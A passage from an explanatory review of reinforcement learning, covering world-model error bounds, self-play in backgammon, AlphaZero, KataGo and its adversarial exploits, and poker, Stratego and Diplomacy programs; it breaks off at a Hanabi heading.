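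Most of this disagreement is about units. Luo and colleagues write the bound with 1/(1−γ)² and the largest reward for a single step. Jiang writes it with 1/(1−γ) and V_max, the largest possible total reward, which equals the largest single-step reward divided by 1−γ. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) gives both the lemma with V_max and the definition of V_max, and substituting the definition into the lemma turns the linear form into the quadratic one. The bound is therefore quadratic in 1/(1−γ) when the error is measured in total reward, and linear when it is measured as a share of V_max. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) scales the total reward to lie between 0 and 1, and gets a bound of min{1, Hε} for H steps with an error of ε per step.

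Under Lobel and Parr's bound for a fixed number of steps without discounting, with ε_T = 0.01 and one point available per step, the error is at most 0.22 points over 10 steps and 21 points over 100. The maximum error grows 95-fold in points but only about tenfold as a share of the points available, from 2.2% to 21%. Over 1,000 steps the share rises to only 80%, because by then, in the worst case, the model's predictions have almost nothing to do with the real system and the error per step can barely increase.

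Practitioners also report errors that explode, which neither form of the lemma predicts. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a bound on the distance between the predicted and the real state that can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Suppose a model of a moving ball adds an error of 1 millimetre at each step, and the dynamics multiply the existing error by 1.1. The prediction can be 16 millimetres off after 10 steps, 1.2 metres after 50 and 138 metres after 100. If the dynamics instead multiply the existing error by 0.9, the total never exceeds 10 millimetres.

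Jiang's explanation is that the lemma and the practitioners measure the one-step error differently. The lemma compares probabilities. A model that predicts a single next position, 1 millimetre away from the true one, gives all its probability to a position that never occurs. Its ε_T is 2, the largest possible value, and for γ = 0.99 the tight bound allows an error of 99 out of 100, even though the model may be excellent. Practitioners usually train a network to make the distance between predicted and actual states small, and a small distance does not imply a small ε_T.

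A small distance does imply a small loss if the value function inside the model is smooth, so that nearby states have similar values. If a millimetre never changes the value by more than 0.01 points, then with an average one-step error of 1 millimetre and γ of 0.99, the loss is at most about 1 point out of 100. This bound again grows only linearly with the horizon. Exponential growth in small discrepancies would instead break the smoothness assumption, because a millimetre now could then mean a large difference later. The assumption is likely to hold for a robot sliding a box across a floor, but not for one balancing a pencil on its tip.

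*On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) tests a version of this idea numerically. Its error bound applies only when discounting outweighs the amplification of discrepancies, so with γ = 0.99 the dynamics and the policy together may enlarge a discrepancy by at most about 1% per step. The bound held in all 525 test problems, but the median real error was about a sixty-fifth of it. In a few problems the real error came within a tenth of a percent of the bound. The tests covered only small problems without randomness.

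A learned model's errors also depend on its design. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) reports the errors of learned models on simulated control tasks, with and without layer normalisation, a standard operation that keeps the numbers inside a neural network in a steady range. Without it, the errors exploded in 16 of 18 set-ups, and with it they stayed under control. The tasks were the same in both cases, so they alone cannot have caused the explosions. This agrees with Jiang's remark that theorists have paid too little attention to the properties of the learned model, which the learner can inspect and change, unlike those of the environment.

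### When more observations do not help

The plug-in approach gets closer to the truth as observations accumulate because it counts what happened. Other ways of fitting a model can settle on a wrong model however much data they have. Jiang gives an example. A program makes a first move that has no effect, and chance puts it in state A or state C with equal probability. In A, going left earns 1 and going right earns 0, and in C the rewards are reversed. A third state, B, gives ½ for either action, but the program never reaches it.

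Researchers sometimes train a model only to predict rewards, on the grounds that nothing else about the future matters for the decision. They give the model the actions that the program took, let it generate its own states, and penalise the squared difference between its rewards and the real ones. The true model does badly on this test because it picks A or C at random, independently of what really happened. Its predicted reward of 0 or 1 is wrong half the time, for an average penalty of ½. A false model that always goes to B predicts a reward of ½, for a penalty of ¼. Training therefore selects the false model, even with unlimited data. The false model also predicts a value of ½ for the best policy, whose true value is 1.

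The flaw arises only in systems with randomness, because otherwise the true model predicts every reward correctly and incurs no penalty. Even without randomness, though, Jiang shows that the number of observations needed to tell the true model from a false one can grow exponentially with the horizon.

More data also cannot fix a model that is unable to represent the truth. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) gives related evidence from imitation learning, where a policy learns to copy an expert. Errors grew strongly with the horizon when the policy could not represent the expert's behavior, whereas earlier experiments with policies that could represent it had found little growth. The comparison suggests that compounding error comes more from approximation error than from too few examples, though the evidence concerns imitation and not world models.

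### Known laws and few unknowns

The tables in these theorems treat each combination of state and action separately, so a thousand observations of a worn machine reveal nothing about a new one. Physical systems are rarely like that, and a learner who knows something about their structure can model them from far fewer observations.

Friction slows a block sliding across a table at a rate of μg, where g is the acceleration due to gravity and μ is the coefficient of friction, a number that depends on the two surfaces. If the learner knows this law, μ is the only unknown. If each measurement of μ has a random error of about 10%, the average of 100 measurements has an error of about 10%/√100 = 1%.

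The friction coefficient μ is enough to predict every slide. A block with μ = 0.3 that starts at 2 metres a second stops after v²/(2μg), or 68 centimetres, and an error of 1% in μ moves the stopping point by 7 millimetres. The same estimate works at any speed and from any starting point. A table with 100 positions, 100 speeds and 10 possible pushes would have 100,000 combinations to observe and would still describe the motion only coarsely. The square-root rule still holds for μ, so halving the error takes four times as many measurements, or 400 in all, but there is only one unknown to estimate instead of 100,000.

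The structure need not be a physical law. *Lyapunov-Based Sample Complexity Analysis for Weakly-Coupled MDPs* studies systems of many parts that change independently once someone has chosen an action for each.

In this 2026 paper, the learner estimates a small table for each part and multiplies the tables together to get the probabilities for the whole. Ten machines with five states and two actions each have 10^10 joint combinations of states and actions, too many to observe thoroughly, but the learner has only 100 rows to estimate, or 10 if the machines are identical. Finding the exact best policy for such a system is still intractable, so the paper uses efficient methods that come close. Once the structure is known, the main constraint is computing rather than observation.

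These savings depend on the assumed structure being right. If friction also changes with speed, a hundred measurements at one speed will give a precise value of μ that is wrong at other speeds. Averaging removes only random errors. A force gauge that reads 5% too high will still read 5% too high after a million measurements. Timor and colleagues prove a similar result for rewards, showing that random noise averages out over many rollouts but systematic bias does not. A learner can check for both problems by measuring at several speeds and with a second gauge, but this requires more observations of a different kind.

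## Experiments with self-play in board games

The rules of a board game are exact, so a program can generate new games without physical measurements, as fast as processors can play them. It also needs an opponent, and in *self-play* that opponent is a copy of the learning program.

### TD-Gammon

The first striking success came in backgammon, a race in which two players roll dice to move checkers around a board. In *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, Tesauro (1995) describes a program he wrote at IBM that learned the game by playing against itself. Looking far ahead is impractical in backgammon because each turn has 21 possible rolls with about 20 legal moves apiece, which gives several hundred continuations, compared with 30 or 40 in chess. A program therefore has to evaluate positions well. Tesauro's earlier program, Neurogammon, had learned to do this from records of expert games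 and played at a strong intermediate level.

TD-Gammon has a neural network that estimates the result from any position. On each turn the program rolls simulated dice, lists the legal moves, scores the position that each would lead to, and plays the best one. It does this for both sides. After every move it adjusts the weights w so that its earlier estimates shift towards its latest one:

w_{t+1} − w_t = α (Y_{t+1} − Y_t) · Σ_{k≤t} λ^{t−k} ∇Y_k

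Here Y_t is the estimate after t moves, α is a small step size, and ∇Y_k is the change in the weights that would raise the estimate for position k fastest. The number λ, between 0 and 1, controls how strongly each correction applies to earlier positions. At the end of the game, the actual result z, which the rules of backgammon determine, replaces Y_{t+1}. Only this last correction compares the network with something other than its own estimates.

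TD-Gammon's weights started out random, so it played its first games terribly, and some lasted thousands of moves, where people need 50 or 60. Within a few thousand games, the network had learned basic tactics such as hitting exposed checkers. After 200,000 games it played as well as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, without having seen any expert games. Tesauro then added the hand-made descriptions of positions that he had used in Neurogammon, so the strongest versions contained some human knowledge. Version 2.1 lost a 40-game session against the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point. Because of the luck of the dice, 40 games are too few to show which of two such closely matched players is better. The program also led experts to change how they play several opening rolls.

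The learning rule may have mattered less than the game. In *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, Pollack and Blair trained a competitive player with a much cruder method. They started with a network whose weights were all zero, made small random changes to it, and shifted the weights towards the changed version when it won.

Tesauro suspected that backgammon was a lucky choice for self-play. The dice push the two copies of the program into positions that neither would have chosen, so the network trains on a wide variety of positions. In a game without chance, he warned, a program could settle into a narrow set of positions and develop a terrible strategy that seems to work because its only opponent uses the same one. Researchers had already seen this happen in checkers and Go.

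### AlphaZero's loop

Go programs stayed at strong amateur level for years. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the top professional Lee Sedol four games to one, about a decade before experts expected it, according to Plaat's textbook *Learning to Play*. AlphaGo had learned partly from human games. Its successor AlphaGo Zero used only self-play, and AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which captured pieces can return to the board. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, presented the full results in 2018, a year after the preprint that first described AlphaZero.

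The self-play loop starts with AlphaZero's network, (p, v) = f_θ(s), where s is the position, p the move probabilities, v the estimated result between −1 and 1, and θ the weights. In chess, p covers 4,672 moves, and the program uses the rules to set the probabilities of illegal ones to zero. The weights are random at first, so p and v are too.

Next comes the search. AlphaZero uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds up a tree of possible continuations one simulation at a time. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows moves that have a high probability p, a good average value so far, or few previous visits. When it reaches a position that is new to the tree, the network evaluates it, and that value goes into the average of every move along the path. During training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for each move. The rules supply each next position, and when a simulation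 reaches the end of a game they also supply its result. (MuZero, a later DeepMind program, does this step with a learned model.)

The search produces new move probabilities, π, equal to each move's share of the visits. Since π comes from looking ahead, it is usually a better guide than p. The program draws a move at random in proportion to π, then repeats the procedure for the other side. It also adds random noise to p at the start of each search. The random draw and the noise vary the play, somewhat as dice do in backgammon. Tesauro had suggested this kind of remedy for chess and Go.

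When the game ends, the rules score it as z = +1, 0 or −1. The program then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

on positions from the games. The first term penalises a wrong forecast of the result. The second is smallest when p equals π, so it trains the network to guess at once what the search took 800 simulations to work out. The third keeps the weights from growing large, with the constant c setting how strongly.

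Suppose a position has three legal moves. The network gives them probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the search gives them 20%, 70% and 10%. The network forecast v = 0.1, and the player went on to win. The first term is then (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81 and the second is 1.14. If the network matched the search probabilities exactly, the second term would fall to 0.80, its minimum for this π.

The updated network plays the next games. Its better guesses improve the next searches, which gives the network better search results to imitate. AlphaGo Zero tested each new network against the old one and replaced the old one only if the new one won 55% of their games. AlphaZero skips this test and always plays with the latest weights.

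The self-play loop calculates the next position, whether the game has ended and the score, without anyone looking at a real board. A robot would have to measure all three.

### The price of four hours

DeepMind trained a separate AlphaZero network for each game, over 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions, or 2.9 billion positions per network. It used 5,000 first-generation TPUs, Google's machine-learning chips, to play the games and 16 newer ones to adjust the weights. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, after 4 hours of training, the champion shogi program Elmo after 2 hours, and the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol after 30 hours. The full runs took 9 hours for chess, 12 hours for shogi and 13 days for Go.

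Training took only hours because so many chips worked in parallel. A single TPU would have needed more than two years to generate the chess games from the first four hours. In the 2017 preprint, Silver and colleagues reported 44 million self-play games for chess, 24 million for shogi and 21 million for Go. Two people playing one chess game an hour, day and night, would need about 5,000 years to play 44 million.

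At the end of training, AlphaZero won 91.2% of its shogi games against Elmo, and 61% of its Go games against an AlphaGo Zero that had trained for the same number of steps. The Go result is notable because AlphaZero did not use the symmetry of the board, which AlphaGo Zero used to turn each position into eight by rotating and reflecting it.

### The match conditions

The chess result caused the most argument. AlphaZero beat Stockfish in their 2017 match with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, but chess professionals and programmers objected to the conditions. *AlphaZero Chess* (Doggers) quotes Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers, who said that the fixed time of one minute per move prevented Stockfish from spending extra time on positions that needed it. He also said that Stockfish ran with more parallel search threads than anyone had properly tested and had far too little memory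 for storing positions it had already evaluated. Romstad expected many more draws under normal conditions, and he called the "4 hours of learning" highly misleading given the hardware used.

Other critics noted that Stockfish played without an opening book, a stored list of good first moves. In *Google's AlphaZero Destroys Stockfish In 100-Game Match* (Klein, 2017), the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who worked on a rival program, said that AlphaZero had in effect built its own book during training, so a fair opponent should have one too.

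DeepMind ran a second match under conditions that addressed most of these complaints. *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* (2018) gives some of the details.

| | First match | Second match |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| Thinking time | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per game plus 15 seconds per move |
| Stockfish's memory for positions | 1 GB | 32 GB |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws, losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
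| AlphaZero's score, with draws as half | 64% | 57% |

The share of draws rose from 72% in the first match to 84% in the second, as Romstad had expected. On the Elo scale, which converts expected scores into rating differences, AlphaZero's 64% score in the first match is a lead of 100 points, and its score in the second is a lead of about 52. AlphaZero had also changed between the matches, so the new conditions may not explain the whole drop. It still won the second match clearly, and it beat a newer Stockfish and a version with a strong opening book.

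Nobody has a neutral way of equalising the hardware, because Stockfish can't use TPUs and AlphaZero's network is built for them. Positions searched per second aren't a fair measure either, since AlphaZero examined 60,000 to Stockfish's 60 million but did far more arithmetic on each. The best evidence comes from games in which AlphaZero had less time. It still won with a tenth of Stockfish's time, and Stockfish came out ahead only when it had thirty times as much. AlphaZero was therefore the stronger player even if its hardware was ten times as powerful as Stockfish's. This comparison leaves out the computing used to train AlphaZero.

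### Why a copy is a good enough opponent

AlphaZero learned by playing against itself and never played Stockfish during training. Self-play can prepare a program for unfamiliar opponents in chess and Go, though practice of this kind fails in many other activities. It can work in these games because the two sides' interests are opposed, which also makes minimax safe.

Suppose two players alternate colours, so that an even match is worth 0 to each, and a program has trained against a copy of itself until no possible change of strategy would earn more than 0 on average against that copy. Any opponent's strategy is one of those possible changes, so no opponent can average more than 0 against the program.

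The guarantee for self-play no longer holds when players' interests overlap or when there are more than two players. Two opponents can gang up on a third, and a strategy that works among copies of itself may fail among people who play differently. The guarantee therefore applies to two-player poker, despite its hidden cards, but not to the seven-player negotiation game Diplomacy.

The guarantee also assumes that the learner reaches such a strategy, and simple self-play may cycle instead. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that always plays the best reply to its latest copy goes from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. One fix is to reply to the average of all past play. In two-player zero-sum games, the averages then approach a safe strategy, which in rock-paper-scissors is to play each option a third of the time.

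The theorem does not cover AlphaZero, which trains against the latest version of itself, uses a network that can only approximate the best strategy, and searches only a tiny part of the game tree. Some researchers nevertheless expected cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, to matter less in a game like Go as players get stronger.

The larger gap is between "no better reply exists" and "the copy has found no better reply". Self-play can only confirm the second.

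### What more computing buys

More computing makes a program stronger, whether it is used in training or while choosing a move. In the 2017 tests, AlphaZero gained more from extra thinking time than Stockfish did. This surprised people because chess programmers had long believed that alpha-beta search, which Stockfish uses, was the better method for chess.

Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because the two searches handle errors differently. Alpha-beta passes the single best value up the tree, so one badly overrated position can decide the move. Monte Carlo tree search averages over many positions, whose errors tend to cancel. If a thousand positions are all really worth 0, and the network's estimates are off by independent random amounts with a typical size of 0.1, the highest estimate will be around 0.32, but the average will usually be within about 0.003 of zero. Real errors are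 not independent, so the benefit in practice is smaller.

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, more systematically measured the effect of training. He trained AlphaZero-style programs to play Hex on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. In Hex, each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Until programs get close to perfect play, one with twice the computing of its opponent wins about two-thirds of the games. Jones notes that the result would be the same in a simple game where each player draws one random number per unit of computing and the highest number wins.

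He also found that the two kinds of computing can replace each other. With ten times as much training, a program needed only about one-fifteenth as much search during play to perform equally well. Larger boards required more computing for the same quality of play, and he could predict how much more from results on smaller boards. Once a program plays perfectly, more computing does not improve its play.

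Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found a similar pattern in Connect Four and Pentago, a game of lining up five marbles. Playing strength followed a power law in computing, so each doubling of computing multiplied the odds of winning by a constant factor, which was about two in Jones's case. Neumann and Gros concluded that earlier champion programs had networks much smaller than the best size for the computing their makers used.

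Better methods can greatly reduce the computing needed. KataGo, an open-source Go program, learns much as AlphaZero does, but its network also learns to predict other things, such as which player will own each point of the board at the end of the game. With this and other changes, it became stronger than two earlier programs, ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero, after 513 GPU-days of training. ELF OpenGo had won all 20 of its games against four top-30 professionals. KataGo's later networks trained for more than 15,000 GPU-days and play at a professional level without any search.

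### Beating KataGo with bad Go

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for the better replies that KataGo's copies had missed. They froze KataGo's weights and trained an opponent solely to beat it. The attacker started from random weights and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so the method required a copy of KataGo to query but not access to its weights. An untrained player would lose every game to a superhuman one, so training began against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as the attacker improved.

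The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early. The game ends when both sides pass, and under the scoring rules KataGo was trained on, a few hopeless attacking stones are enough to stop a large area from counting as KataGo's territory. Human players would normally agree that those stones were dead and remove them, so one could fairly call this a technicality.

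Wang and colleagues then blocked the trick by forbidding KataGo to pass while passing could still affect the result, and trained a new attacker. Its wins don't depend on the scoring convention. It lets KataGo build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounds the group and captures it. KataGo doesn't defend the group until it is too late.

This attacker won all 1,048 of its games against the repaired KataGo playing without search. It still won 95.7% of games when KataGo used 4,096 *visits* per move, a measure of how much the program searches. At that setting KataGo is much stronger than any human. The original version of KataGo lost 72% of its games with 10 million visits per move. Training the attacker took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

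Ordinary amateurs beat the attacker, which beats KataGo, which beats those amateurs. Great skill was supposed to remove such cycles. Human experts can also learn the ring trick and use it without a computer to beat several superhuman programs. Wang and colleagues cite a separate attack, by Timbers and colleagues, on a replica of AlphaZero. The attack won 90% of games when the replica did not search and 65% when it searched with 800 visits.

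These attacks measure *exploitability*, the amount by which the best possible opponent can beat the value of the game. If a win scores +1 and a loss −1, and the players alternate colours, an attacker who wins 72% of games averages 0.44 per game, whereas a perfect player would concede an average of 0. KataGo's true exploitability may be higher, because a stronger attacker may exist.

### Why unlimited games did not cover everything

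KataGo's problem came from the positions it trained on, not from a lack of information. The rules determine whether the ring of stones can escape capture, and a long enough search would show it.

Go has about 10^172 possible positions. A run of 2.9 billion training positions covers roughly one in 10^162, and the network has to generalise to the rest. It does so remarkably well for positions like those in its training data, but self-play produces the positions that two strong and nearly identical players reach. If neither copy can attack a ring group, ring groups survive, their owner tends to win, and the result z reinforces the network's high evaluation of them. Another million games of the same kind reinforce it further. Tesauro warned of something very similar in 1995, though he had bad strategies in mind, and KataGo's strategy is excellent in nearly all positions.

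The loss function also gives rare positions little weight, because it averages over the training positions and common ones dominate the average. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, found that AlphaZero-style programs learn positions roughly in order of how often they occur. In some games, larger networks did not play better, seemingly because they used their extra capacity on positions near the end, which are unusually common in those games but less important.

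The random noise in self-play doesn't fix KataGo's weakness to the ring attack. The noise makes the program try an odd move now and then, but the attack takes a long series of moves that look pointless until the last few. The attacker found this sequence because it was rewarded only for beating KataGo, not for playing well in general.

That suggests finding the attacks and training on them, which also requires no observations, only more computing. KataGo's developers did this by adding positions from attacks to the training data. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tests the resulting networks. Against the network of December 2023, a newly trained ring attacker won 65% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 visits per move. In February 2024 KataGo's developer added positions from that attacker and another one to the training data. A further attacker then won 56% of games against the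 network of May 2024, even though KataGo searched 65,536 visits per move. These win rates are lower than the original ones, so the training helped, but it has not taught KataGo to handle ring groups in general.

The same study tried two other defences. One repeated the cycle of attack and retraining over many rounds. The other replaced KataGo's type of network, which processes the board by combining neighbouring points, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. New attackers beat both defences. Most of the reliable attacks were new versions of the ring, larger or differently shaped inside, and a human player can easily answer all the ones the study illustrates correctly. The latest network it tested dates from May 2024, so it doesn't show how later versions of KataGo would do.

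## Experiments in games with hidden information or human partners

Poker players cannot see one another's cards, and players of the card game Hanabi must cooperate with very little communication. The rules of both games are as exact as those of chess, but a player cannot tell from them what an opponent holds or how a partner will interpret a hint. Programs trained by self-play have played well despite hidden cards but badly with unfamiliar partners.

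### Why the value of a hand depends on beliefs

Suppose Ann and Bob each put $1 into a pot, and Ann draws a card that only she sees and that is equally likely to be strong or weak. She can then check or bet another $2. If she checks, she wins the $2 pot with a strong card and loses it with a weak one. If she bets, Bob can fold and leave her the pot, or call by adding $2 himself. If he calls, Ann wins the $6 pot with a strong card and loses it with a weak one.

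If Ann bets only with strong cards, Bob's best response is to fold whenever she bets, and she averages $1 a hand, counting her first dollar as already spent. If she bets with every card, Bob's best response is to call every time, and she again averages $1. If she bets with all her strong cards and half of her weak ones, she averages $1.50 whatever Bob does. A third of her bets are then bluffs, so calling wins Bob $4 a third of the time and loses him $2 otherwise, which averages zero.

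How much Ann wins with a strong card therefore depends on how she would have played a weak one, because that determines what Bob believes when she bets. The value of a chess position doesn't depend on how a player would have acted in a different position, and methods built for chess can fail badly in games like this one. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* gives the example of rock-paper-scissors in which one player chooses first but keeps the choice hidden. A program that looks one move ahead, and assumes that the opponent will pick each option a third of the time, calculates that all three of its own options are worth zero. It may then always play rock, and lose every round once the opponent notices.

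### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Most strong poker programs find their strategies with *counterfactual regret minimisation* (CFR), a form of self-play. After each hand, the program goes back over one player's decisions and works out what each available action would have earned if everyone's strategy had stayed the same. The *regret* for an action a after T rounds is the running total

R_T(a) = Σ_t [ v_t(a) − v_t ],

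where v_t(a) is what the action would have earned on average in round t and v_t is what the player's strategy earned. In the next round, the program chooses among the actions with positive regret, usually in proportion to their regrets.

The program deals the cards, so it knows both hands, but it keeps one set of regrets for all the deals that look the same to the player who has to decide. Bob has a single strategy for "Ann has bet", and its regrets average over her strong and weak cards in the proportions her current strategy produces. The calculation therefore produces his beliefs about her cards, and nobody has to supply them.

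In the example, both players start by choosing at random. Half of Ann's bets are bluffs, so calling earns Bob $1 on average and he begins to call every time. Bluffs now lose $2 each, so Ann stops bluffing. Bob's calls then lose money and he folds more often, which makes bluffing profitable again. The strategies keep swinging, but their average approaches a *Nash equilibrium*, as it does in rock-paper-scissors. This is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own. Here Ann bluffs with half of her weak cards and Bob calls half of her bets.

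No amount of computing will show Bob which card Ann holds on a particular hand, but the best way to bet without knowing it follows from the rules.

### Libratus and Pluribus

Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, in which players can bet any amount they have, contains about 10^161 decision points, so no program can visit them all. Libratus, which Brown and Sandholm (2017) built at Carnegie Mellon University, first used CFR to solve a simplified version of the game. This version included only some bet sizes, mostly ones that earlier poker programs had favoured, and grouped similar hands together. On the last betting round, the grouping reduced 2.4 billion possible hands to 1.25 million groups. Solving the simplified game produced an overall strategy called the blueprint. From the third betting round onwards, Libratus calculated a finer strategy for its actual situation, using a method designed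 to stop the opponent from profiting from the change.

The blueprint alone was about as good as the best earlier program, losing to it by 8 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a margin of error of 15 (the big blind is the larger of two forced bets that open each hand). With the finer calculation, Libratus beat the same program by 63 thousandths, with a margin of error of 28. In January 2017 it played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four professionals who specialise in the two-player game, and won by 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand.

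Libratus made some use of observations. Each night it computed replies to the opening bet sizes that the professionals had used most and that were furthest from those in its blueprint. It used the professionals' bets mainly to choose what to compute, since the replies were meant to work against any opponent and not to exploit these four.

According to Carnegie Mellon University, Libratus used around 15 million core hours to develop its strategies. Pluribus, which Brown and Sandholm presented in 2019, needed 12,400, or roughly $144 of rented computing. Pluribus plays six-player poker, where no theorem guarantees that self-play produces a safe strategy. When it looks ahead, it assumes that each player can continue in any of four ways: by following the blueprint strategy it computed in advance, or by following a version of it biased towards folding, calling or raising. A lopsided plan, such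 as always playing rock in rock-paper-scissors, then scores badly because an opponent could switch to the continuation that punishes it. Before acting, Pluribus also works out what it would do with every hand it might hold, so that its bets reveal little about the hand it has.

Pluribus, which learned poker entirely from its own games, played 10,000 hands with five professionals at the table and won 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 25. Brown and Sandholm consider this a very high rate, but even after a statistical correction for the luck of the cards, the data are compatible with anything from breaking even to about twice that rate. In another 10,000 hands, in which one professional at a time faced five copies of the program, it won 32 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 15. Together, the two independent results make it likely that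 Pluribus was the better player, though by how much is unclear.

### Stratego

A hold'em player has only 1,326 possible hands, so a program can keep a probability for each. In the board game Stratego, each side can arrange its 40 pieces, whose types the opponent can't see, in more than 10^33 ways. DeepMind's program DeepNash learned Stratego by playing about 5.5 billion games against itself. It won 42 of 50 games on a website in 2022, but at the world championship the following year it lost to most of the highest-ranked players who played it.

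*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) reports a much stronger program, Ataraxos. Its main network learns by self-play, with a penalty for straying too far from random play, because self-play with hidden information tends to cycle between strategies, as Ann and Bob did. Ataraxos starts with a strong penalty and large adjustments to the network, then reduces both during training.

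A second network learns to guess the opponent's hidden pieces. It trains on the program's own games, where the correct answers are available. To choose a move, Ataraxos draws plausible arrangements from this network, plays out 1,000 continuations up to 40 moves deep, and shifts its policy moderately towards the moves that did best. When Sokota and colleagues removed the limit on how far the search could shift the policy from the main network's, the program's rating fell from 2,218 to 1,733, well below the 2,095 it reached with no search. The search simulates an opponent that plays like Ataraxos, and without a limit it exploits peculiarities of that simulated opponent that other players do not share.

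Training Ataraxos took 163 million games and cost less than $8,000 at 2025 prices. Sokota and colleagues estimate that DeepNash cost $3 million to $4.5 million. Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and finished with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Niemeijer knew that its strategy was fixed and had three weeks to look for weaknesses. Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 games against visitors to the 2025 world championship. Sokota and colleagues could not test it directly against DeepNash because, according to DeepMind, DeepNash's code no longer runs.

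Twenty games against a person tested Ataraxos less thoroughly than trained attackers tested KataGo when they found its blind spot in Go, so Ataraxos may have similar weaknesses. But *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) also reports strong play against people, in a fast-moving strategy game with hidden information. Its program trained for seven days on four GPUs, beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18, and ranked first in all ten weekly standings during two months on the public ladder.

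Hidden information made these games harder to compute, and for years good play took a lot of computing power, but human data did not become necessary again.

### Why self-play can settle on the wrong convention

Suppose two partners each choose left or right, and both earn a point if their choices match. Both always choosing left is a stable convention, and so is both always choosing right. A program that trains with copies of itself will settle on one of these conventions by chance and score perfectly, but it will score nothing with a partner who has learned the other.

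A computer with unlimited power could list both conventions but could not tell which one a stranger follows. The problem is limited by information even though its rules are completely known. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) say in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that self-play can likewise fail with human partners, even with infinite computing and memory. Two-player games with opposed interests do not have this problem, because an equilibrium strategy is safe whichever equilibrium the opponent has chosen.

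The same problem can arise without a shared goal when there are more than two players. Brown and Sandholm describe a game in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Every evenly spaced arrangement is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If each player independently computes an equilibrium and takes a place in it, the players will almost certainly not be evenly spaced. Six-player poker has the same theoretical problem, but it gives players little to coordinate on, which is probably why Pluribus did not need human data.

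### Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and nobody gets far without temporary allies. In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk and can signal only through their moves. They all write their orders at the same time, and a unit can support another's attack only if the two orders match exactly, so allies need a shared expectation about who attacks and who supports.

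Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA without any human games. At each turn it picks candidate moves for every player, uses regrets to approximate an equilibrium among them one turn ahead, and trains its networks on the result. They first tested the method on a two-player version, France against Austria, which keeps the map and the rules but removes the need for allies. DORA averaged 87% over 26 games against top human players, or 78% after a correction for luck. An attacker trained against it still beat it about 90% of the time, so again an agent that outplayed people was easy to exploit.

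In the seven-player game they compared DORA with two agents that used human data. SearchBot, an earlier program, learned from human games and looked one turn ahead. The other used DORA's learning method but started from networks trained on human games, and it kept using a human-trained network to choose its candidate moves. Each figure below is the average share of the points that one agent won against six copies of another. Equal players would average 14.3%.

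| Single agent | With six SearchBots | With six DORAs | With six human-started agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | – | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| DORA (no human data) | 11.0% | – | 2.2% |
| Human-started agent | 36.3% | 3.2% | – |

Among opponents that play roughly as people do, the human-started agent won more than three times as much as DORA. It and every other outsider did very badly among copies of DORA. A second DORA, trained in the same way from a different random start, scored only 3% to 8% when it and the original met in this format. The two were about equally good, so it is more likely that each had settled on its own conventions. All the players were programs, so the comparison shows only how well the agents play with imitations of people.

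The 2022 study put agents at tables with real people. It also found that starting from human play was not enough, because self-play still drifted away from human conventions. The remedy was to keep pulling the agent back throughout training. A planner called piKL chooses a policy π that maximises

expected reward − λ · D(π‖τ),

where τ is a policy that imitates human players and D measures how far π departs from it. Suppose people support an attack from the north 90% of the time and from the south 10%, and the planner estimates that the south is worth 0.05 points more. With λ = 0.1 it chooses the south 15% of the time, and with λ = 0.01 it does so 94% of the time. The researchers' agent, Diplodocus, assumes that other players have a range of values of λ, and itself plays with a low one. It can therefore expect roughly human behaviour from others without copying human mistakes.

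Diplodocus took part in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had one program and six people, all anonymous. The two versions of Diplodocus had the highest average scores of all participants who played more than two games, and ranked first and third on an Elo scale.

The full game of Diplomacy includes written negotiation. Meta's Cicero, also from 2022, combined a planner of this kind with a language model trained on messages from games between people. In an anonymous online league, it finished in the top tenth of participants who had played more than one game. An agent trained from scratch would be hard to use as a comparison because, as Bakhtin and colleagues point out, self-play with free communication would almost certainly not produce English.

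### Hanabi

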